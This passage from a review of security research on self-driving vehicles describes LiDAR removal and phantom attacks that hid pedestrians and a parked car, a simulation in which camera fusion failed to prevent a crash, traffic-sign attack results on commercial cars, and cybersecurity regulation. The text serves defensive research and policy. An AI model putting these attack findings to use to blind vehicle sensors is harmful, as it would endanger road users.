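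The results for the AT128 are much weaker than the attack success rates suggest. Without an attack, its detector missed the pedestrian about half the time at 10 to 40 metres. Between 20 and 30 metres, where a detection matters most, the attack had no measurable effect on how often the detector missed them. Sato and colleagues explain that their device sometimes failed to pick up the LiDAR's pulses and so did not launch the attack for that scan. They expect a more sensitive receiver or better timing to solve this.

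The adapted attack worked far better when nothing was moving. In a 20-degree sector, it removed every point from the AT128's scan and 96 per cent of points from the XT32's. The original attack had removed only about a hundred points from the XT32, which uses fingerprinting. The adapted attack also made the XT32's detector miss a car parked 12 metres away in 98 per cent of scans over 15 seconds. Even so, the driving tests suggest that fingerprinting makes hiding attacks harder.

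In a separate test, Autoware drove a small vehicle towards an inflatable mock car. Without an attack, the vehicle stopped 7 metres short. When Sato and colleagues removed the mock car's LiDAR points, the vehicle drove into it. They limited the speed to 5 km/h to avoid damage. The software found obstacles by grouping nearby LiDAR points instead of using a learned detector. In a phantom attack, a false wall made the same vehicle stop from 15 km/h and kept it stopped until the attack ended.

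Sato and colleagues hid a pedestrian from a car that a human was driving at road speed, and they caused a real collision at walking pace with software in control. They consider a crash at higher speed very likely, but their test site did not allow them to try one. They also suggest that cars check their scans for the random pattern that both removal attacks leave.

### A camera that detects the car but cannot prevent the crash

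Yoshida, Sato and colleagues examined whether a camera would have prevented such a crash (*Discovering Sensor-Fusion-Vulnerabilities in autonomous driving systems against LiDAR attacks*, poster, 2025). They connected Autoware Universe, a newer version of the driving software, to a simulator and deleted LiDAR points from the area around a parked car, at the removal rates measured in the tests with moving vehicles. They left the camera images unchanged.

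The simulated vehicle hit the parked car in all five runs with LiDAR alone. It also hit the car in all five runs with each of two versions that combined a camera with LiDAR, even though the camera could still detect the car.

The reason is the same as in the earlier tests of Autoware against the Physical Removal Attack. Autoware uses the camera only to confirm or reject clusters of LiDAR points, so the camera cannot add an object by itself. Its learned LiDAR detectors offer another way to detect objects, but they need the same points.

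The result is preliminary because the team repeated the same parked-car scenario under identical conditions, and five runs are too few for a precise estimate. An attack that caused a collision only 55 per cent of the time would still cause one in every run in about one of 20 sets of five. But the weakness in the software's design does not depend on the number of runs.

### Tests on commercial systems

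Carmakers' own software may behave differently from the open-source systems in most of these studies. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested published attacks on commercial vehicles' sign recognition. They found lower success rates overall than they had expected, and suggest that one major reason may be that many commercial systems store a sign's location after detecting it.

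This memory makes it much harder to hide a sign than to fake one. Suppose the system has 22 frames in which to detect a stop sign and remembers the sign after a single detection. If the frames are independent, an attack that hides the sign in 90 per cent of frames hides it for the whole approach only 10 per cent of the time. The system will remember a fake sign on 90 per cent of approaches even if it detects the sign in only 10 per cent of frames. Wang and colleagues calculate that the success rates of the two kinds of attack can differ by more than 93 percentage points. They also found that testing an attack on the recognition model alone can misstate its effect on the whole system by about 50 points.

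This kind of memory suits signs because they stay in place. If a car remembered a pedestrian's position for as long, it might brake for someone who had already left the road. A missed sign is also less directly dangerous than a missed pedestrian. Zhang and colleagues note that it leads to a collision only in particular situations, such as when a car misses a stop sign while another vehicle is crossing.

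All the attacks on road vehicles described so far were researchers' experiments, so they don't show how often criminals attempt such attacks. Before publishing their findings, Sato and colleagues shared them with companies that use LiDAR in highly automated vehicles. The researchers acknowledge that robotaxi operators may already have their own countermeasures.

### What regulators expect

UN Regulation No. 155, which took effect in 2021, requires carmakers to assess a new model's cybersecurity risks before an authority approves it, and to manage those risks throughout the vehicle's life. The threats it lists include forged satellite positioning messages and manipulated sensor data, such as when someone uses a magnet to interfere with a gearbox sensor. Carmakers must show that they have dealt with the relevant risks, but the regulation does not prescribe a particular test for cameras, LiDARs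 or radars.

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) covers sensor attacks more specifically in its voluntary guidance, *Cybersecurity Best Practices for the Safety of Modern Vehicles* (2022). It advises manufacturers to consider spoofed satellite navigation signals, altered road signs, jamming and spoofing of LiDAR and radar, and camera blinding. Neither document sets a limit on how long an attack may prevent a moving car from detecting a pedestrian.
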